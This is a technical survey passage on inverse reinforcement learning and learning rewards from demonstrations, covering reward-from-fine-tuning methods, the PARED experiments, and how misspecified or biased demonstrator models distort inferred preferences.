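A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of about 0.69, and one whose probability halved gets about −0.69. The model then writes new answers to the training prompts and learns from these rewards. In effect, this pushes it further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it.

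The method was tested on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations and no new prompts. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o on three benchmarks, the new model beat the fine-tuned one 55 to 67 percent of the time.

A control experiment shows that the additional practice wasn't enough on its own. Without the halfway copy, the reward is just $\log\pi_{\text{final}}$, which the equivalence theorem supplies. Models that practised on that reward won only 40 to 51 percent of comparisons with the fine-tuned model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens lower the total and the reward favours short answers. The gain therefore depends on the comparison with the halfway copy, which the theorem doesn't provide.

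Swamy and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to attribute gains to practice alone. They analyse a variant of self-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the demonstrations over its own answers. With a linear loss, its average update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, because the term for the model's own answers amounts to rewarding every answer equally, which has no effect on average.

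### PARED

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested a more explicit reward in a method called PARED. Although the title refers to humans, the demonstrations came from a language model, GPT-5.1, which answered each prompt once for adults and once for children.

PARED describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, the shares of five topics, and the answer's length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to tell demonstrations from the trained model's answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. As in GAIL, training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the model, with a penalty if the model moves too far from its starting point.

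The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts for each audience. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its verdict changed. In the table, "evaluator's scores" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats each demonstration as better than a saved answer from the model.

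| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Evaluator's scores alone | 72.4% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, then evaluator's scores | 73.8% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |

With 4,000 demonstrations, copying did better than the learned reward, and combining them did best. With 500, the learned reward did better than copying, and fine-tuning before using it added almost nothing.

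### Separating the reward from the extra training

The rise from 79.0 to 85.8 percent doesn't show that the reward helped, because the second stage also gave the model 1,250 more training steps, practice on its own answers, and scores from a 27-billion-parameter evaluator that fine-tuning didn't use. The rise from 57.9 to 65.5 percent with 500 demonstrations has the same problem, and for that case Wiliński and colleagues don't report a run that used only the evaluator's scores.

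Training on the evaluator's scores is a much better control, because it used the same number of steps, kind of practice and evaluator. After fine-tuning, it reached 73.8 percent, worse than fine-tuning alone and 12 points below the learned reward. So practice and a good evaluator don't explain PARED's result on this model. The demonstrations added information about how to weigh the scores, along with the topics and the length.

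This advantage disappears without fine-tuning first. The learned reward reached 72.1 percent and the evaluator's scores reached 72.4 percent, although the scores require only prompts and no demonstrations. The 72.4 percent is also higher than any result PARED achieved with 500 demonstrations, though the run on the scores had more training prompts.

The comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because DPO also learned from saved answers instead of fresh ones and took 250 steps instead of 1,250. The 95 percent intervals for 82.0 and 85.8 percent also overlap.

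Another comparison keeps the practice the same and changes only whether the classifier continues to learn. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier after initial training, the fine-tuned model learned to write longer answers, which scored higher. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate against the original model was only 58.1 percent. The version with the updated classifier won 84.2 percent of direct comparisons with it. When they removed length from the features, freezing the classifier made almost no difference, with win rates of 83.7 and 84.6 percent. The same amount of practice can therefore improve or damage a model, depending on the reward.

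It is less clear that PARED's reward works by bringing the model closer to the demonstrations. When training started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, the distance between the model's answers and the demonstrations, measured on the eight features, roughly tripled while the judged quality of the answers rose. The judge may also prefer certain styles for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

The most important control, which replaced the learned reward with the evaluator's scores, gave the opposite result on a second model, Gemma 3-4B. With fine-tuning alone, Gemma won 50.1 percent of comparisons with the original model. Adding a second stage with the learned reward raised this to 61.8 percent, but using the evaluator's scores in that stage, which don't use the demonstrations, raised it to 75.9 percent.

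## What happens when the expert is not optimal in the way assumed

So far the demonstrators have been skilled or made mistakes that followed a known pattern. Now suppose a demonstrator in the two-state example wants to be in B but believes the buttons are swapped. In A it presses "stay", expecting to switch to B, and remains in A. In B it presses "move", expecting to stay, and leaves. If it never corrects this belief, its policy is "stay in A, move in B", which is worth 0 starting from A under its own reward.

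A researcher who knows how the buttons really work, and assumes that the demonstrator knows too, calculates $V_A = 10R_A$ and $V_B = R_B + 9R_A$. The Ng-Russell condition is now $V_A \ge V_B$, which reduces to

$$R_A \ge R_B$$

This is the reverse of the truth. The true reward (0, 1) fails the test and (1, 0) passes it. A bad fit can't explain the poor result, because the behaviour is optimal for somebody who likes A.

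Modelling the behaviour as noisy leads to the same mistake. If the demonstrator presses the button it thinks is better 71 percent of the time, maximum causal entropy IRL infers a reward difference of exactly 1 between the two states, with the wrong sign. More recordings make the estimate more precise but don't correct the sign. A second environment doesn't help either if the demonstrator always has the buttons backwards. After the researcher swaps them, the demonstrator believes they are in their original layout, so it again stays in A and leaves B.

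If the researcher knew what dynamics the demonstrator believes in, they could easily correct for the mistake by inferring the reward under those dynamics and then planning with the real ones. The main difficulty is finding out what the demonstrator believes.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the general form of this problem. They describe a person by a reward $r$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(r)$ and has to infer both $r$ and $p$ from it.

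Without assumptions about the planner, this is impossible. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, such as the one that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Here are three ways to split the behaviour in the example:

| Reward (A, B) | Planner | What would help the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Plans perfectly, but with the buttons swapped | Taking it to B |
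| (1, 0) | Plans perfectly, with the right buttons | Leaving it in A |
| (0, 0) | Presses "stay" in A and "move" in B out of habit | Nothing makes a difference |

All three predict the same press in every state, so no further recordings from this environment can separate them.

An assistant that doesn't know which split is right has no safe policy. If each state's reward lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss when starting in A is 18, for instance from staying there when the reward is (−1, 1). Pressing buttons at random limits the loss to 9, and no policy guarantees a smaller one. More generally, for every policy there is some reward under which the loss is at least half the largest possible, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues.

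### Why simplicity doesn't select the right split

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
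2. Some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One is a reward of zero with a planner that ignores it. Another is a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
3. Flipping the sign of the reward, and having the planner flip it back, gives another pair that fits. This makes the program only slightly longer, but the person now wants the opposite.

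The false belief in the example amounts to such a flip. When rewards depend only on the state, an expert who wrongly believes the buttons are swapped follows the same policy as one who understands the buttons and tries to collect as little reward as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is more complex than the useless ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. This evidence is only suggestive, but the problem with the sign doesn't depend on the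 conjecture.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one that writes the right pair as the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code.

### What the extra assumptions have to supply

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't derive these assumptions from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and propose building them into IRL.

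Such an assumption has to favour one split over others that fit equally well. Suppose a researcher believes that 1 person in 100 prefers A and, independently, 1 in 20 confuses the buttons. The chance that a person wants B and is confused is $0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0495$, and the chance that a person wants A and isn't confused is $0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.0095$. After seeing somebody stay in A and leave B, the researcher should be about 84 percent sure that this person wants B. The behaviour narrows the possibilities to these two, but the odds between them come entirely from the assumptions. A researcher who assumes that nobody confuses the buttons will wrongly be certain that this person wants A.

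An assumption about the reward can also let a learner improve on a suboptimal expert. Syed and Schapire treated as known whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, so their game-theoretic algorithm could improve on a bad driver.

Knowing how a person reaches decisions would also help an observer infer what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact negatives here. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to assume that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain has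 no labelled variables.

### A definition of robustness

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and the demonstrator's real behaviour. Some mismatch is certain when the demonstrator is a person. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that human data differ observably from data generated by the standard models, and ask how large a mismatch each model can tolerate.

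Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the demonstrator's real way of turning a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the researcher sees the policy $g(r^*)$ and finds a reward $\hat r$ that explains it, so $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if, for all rewards,

$$f(\hat r) = g(r^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; \hat r \equiv r^*$$

The symbol $\equiv$ means "equivalent for the purpose", for which Skalse and Abate use two standards. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one when $f$ is the correct model of the demonstrator, and that $f$ can produce every policy the demonstrator might follow.

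In the false-belief example, $f$ is optimality with the real buttons and $g$ is optimality with the swapped ones. The researcher infers $\hat r = (1, 0)$, but the true reward is $r^* = (0, 1)$, so the inferred reward fails both standards.

### What the three standard models tolerate

The table combines these results with those in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). "Not tolerated" means that no guarantee holds for all rewards.

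| What the researcher gets wrong | Exactly optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of randomness ($\beta$ or $\alpha$) | No such parameter | Ranking of policies stays correct | Ranking of policies stays correct |
| The pattern of mistakes, with the best action still the most frequent | Not tolerated | Optimal policies stay correct | Not tolerated |
| The discount factor | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
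| The dynamics | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
| The policy, by a small amount in any direction | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |

A wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. The exact-optimality model is not robust to any deviation from optimality, because under that model every action the demonstrator takes, including a mistake, counts as a best action.

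The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust. If the demonstrator in the two-state example presses the wrong button one time in ten, regardless of how much reward it loses, a researcher using the model will misestimate the size of the differences but still identify the best action in each state. This works only if the best action is the most frequent one, which isn't true of a soft-optimal demonstrator. The soft-optimal traveller described earlier usually took the direct train, although the other route was worth more. A researcher who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that this traveller preferred the direct train.

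### How a tiny error can mislead

A slightly wrong discount factor might be expected to cause a slightly wrong reward. To check, Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper replaces equivalence with a distance between rewards, called a STARC metric. It removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies rank, scales what remains to the same length, and compares the results. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. For all three models, an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, rules out any guarantee that the distance stays below 0.5. (For the discount factor, the agent's actions must have some effect on where it goes.)

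This happens because the reward is ambiguous. In the earlier detour example, the hidden changes of $0.9X$ and $X$ cancel for an algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9. If the demonstrator's discount factor is really 0.91, the changes make the detour worth $0.01X$ less to the demonstrator. When $X$ is above 200, this loss exceeds the detour's original advantage of 2.

Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect when the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose "move" in A succeeds half of the time, but the researcher believes it succeeds 51 percent of the time. A reward of 98 for success and −102 for failure then averages zero per attempt in the researcher's model, but −2 in reality.

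As with transfer, both cases require hidden terms that are huge compared with the values they distort. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out such cases by restricting the candidate rewards, provided that the true reward remains among them. Large errors can also occur without such huge terms, as in the examples of the false belief about the buttons and the assumption that Harold Zurcher was myopic.

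Small changes to the policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, because very different rewards can produce nearly the same policy. The rewards (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. Yet a soft-optimal agent with $\alpha = 1$ moves out of A 50.02 percent of the time under one and 49.98 percent under the other. An observer would need about 20 million presses in A to tell them apart with 98 percent reliability, and even a tiny error in the model could lead the observer to infer the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem.

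In the original environment, though, choosing the wrong one of these two rewards loses at most 0.009 in value, and this counts as the largest possible error only because the metric ignores scale. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof concerns only rewards that are very close to making all policies equal, and that such rewards are unlikely. If the researcher knows that the two states differ by at least 1, the corresponding percentages are 71 and 29, so a small flaw can't lead the researcher to mistake one reward for the other.

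### Preferences that change with time

The standard models all discount exponentially, so each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural scientists find that hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0.

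With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so buying the membership and exercising is better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this reversal:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.
- A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
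- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and goes home without buying.

All three have the same reward. A researcher who watches the naive person and assumes optimal behaviour with exponential discounting has to conclude that this person doesn't mind paying for a membership they don't use. With a price of −1, buying a membership and going straight home is never optimal, whatever the discount factor.

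Knowing the discount function doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate consider noisy versions of the three types, in tasks that always end after a limited number of steps and where actions affect what happens next. Unless the demonstrator's discounting over the first step equals the exponential factor, for every reward there is another that explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. An assistant meant to plan for the person more consistently than the person does therefore can't find the right plan from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the researcher assumes the wrong discount function.

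### Which goals each error damages

None of these errors has to prevent a researcher from achieving the traditional goal. For any policy that doesn't randomise, a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others makes it optimal. Success at this goal is therefore no evidence that the model of behaviour is right. The other four goals suffer to different degrees:

| Error | Performing as well as the demonstrator | Transfer to a new environment | Describing every reward that fits | Learning what the demonstrator wants |
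|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the buttons | Succeeds, with a value of 0 | Agent seeks A | Set excludes the true reward | Preference reversed |
| Wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ | No effect | No added harm | Set contains a multiple of the true reward | Order right, strength wrong |
| Wrong discount factor | No effect on copying actions | Can fail | Set can exclude the true reward | Can be badly wrong |
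| Naive gym member treated as consistent | Copies the unused membership | Can fail | Set excludes the true reward | Seems not to mind paying |
| Small error in the observed policy | Small loss | Can fail if the training environments are too alike | Set can exclude the true reward | Weak preferences can reverse |

Imitation is least affected when the demonstrator is not optimal in the way assumed, because it compares the learner with what the demonstrator did, not with what the demonstrator was trying to do. A learner that exactly copies a confused demonstrator meets the goal of apprenticeship learning but is useless to the demonstrator. A wrong discount factor can still harm imitation if the method matches only feature counts, because counts calculated with that factor can agree while the values differ.

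### Modelling and learning biases

The most direct remedy is to model the demonstrator more accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann describe 2015 work by Evans and colleagues that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. According to Skalse and Abate's longer paper, experiments in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

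Chan and colleagues also show that a bias can help a researcher infer the reward if the researcher knows about it. In one of their examples, a person near a hole could try for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so only the optimist's behaviour shows which reward is larger.

Other researchers have tried to learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) represented the demonstrator's planning by a differentiable planner, a planning procedure that gradient descent can adjust, and trained it to reproduce the demonstrations. This could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the trainable planner was only an approximation, and using it instead of an exact planner worsened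 the results far more than learning the bias improved them. Shah and colleagues recommended combining flexible learning with known facts about human biases.

### Limiting how suboptimal the demonstrator can be

A researcher may be able to bound how suboptimal a demonstrator is without knowing what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible reward set as all rewards whose non-compatibility (the demonstrator's suboptimality under that reward) lies between two known numbers, $L$ and $U$.

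For the confused demonstrator in the two-state example, the non-compatibility of a reward is $9(R_B - R_A)$ if B has the higher reward, and 0 otherwise. Setting $U = 0$ assumes optimality, which excludes the true reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting $L = 0$ and $U = 9$ keeps every possible reward, including the true one. A positive lower limit is much more informative. If the researcher knows that the demonstrator loses at least 4.5 by its own standards, then $R_B - R_A \ge 0.5$, so the researcher can correctly infer that B has the higher reward without knowing about the buttons.

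Poiani and colleagues (2024) studied the case with $L = 0$ and showed that suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible set when the researcher also has an optimal demonstrator. In the two-state example, the optimal demonstrator shows that $R_B \ge R_A$, but not by how much. If a second demonstrator always stays in A and the researcher knows that this loses at most 4.5, the difference is at most 0.5.

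In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues dispense with the optimal demonstrator. For each demonstrator $k$, the researcher declares an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on its suboptimality, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits:

$$\bigcap_{k}\Big\{r:\; \max_\pi V_r^\pi(s_0) - V_r^{\pi_k}(s_0) \le \epsilon_k\Big\}$$

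The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which gives the limits a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. The constraints are linear, so a linear program can search this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and the demonstrators' limits are small. A second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator or mixture is close, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it.

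The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The results measure the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, so lower is better. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the combined behaviour of demonstrators who each ignored most of the portals.

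In another test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools and called the others incorrectly. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score responses. When trained on demonstrations from all five, it scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 percent, worse than chance.

These demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so they could compensate for one another. The method also depends on the declared limits, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high ones and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data.

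Upper limits can't correct a mistake that all the demonstrators share. If everyone in the two-state example has the buttons backwards, everyone is exactly optimal under (1, 0), so that reward satisfies any limit. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues maximise the demonstrators' lead over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as pressing buttons at random. Here the random policy is better under the true reward, with a value of 4.5 from A compared with the demonstrators' 0. Among state-only rewards, the rule would still select (1, 0), because the demonstrators spend more time in A than the random policy does.
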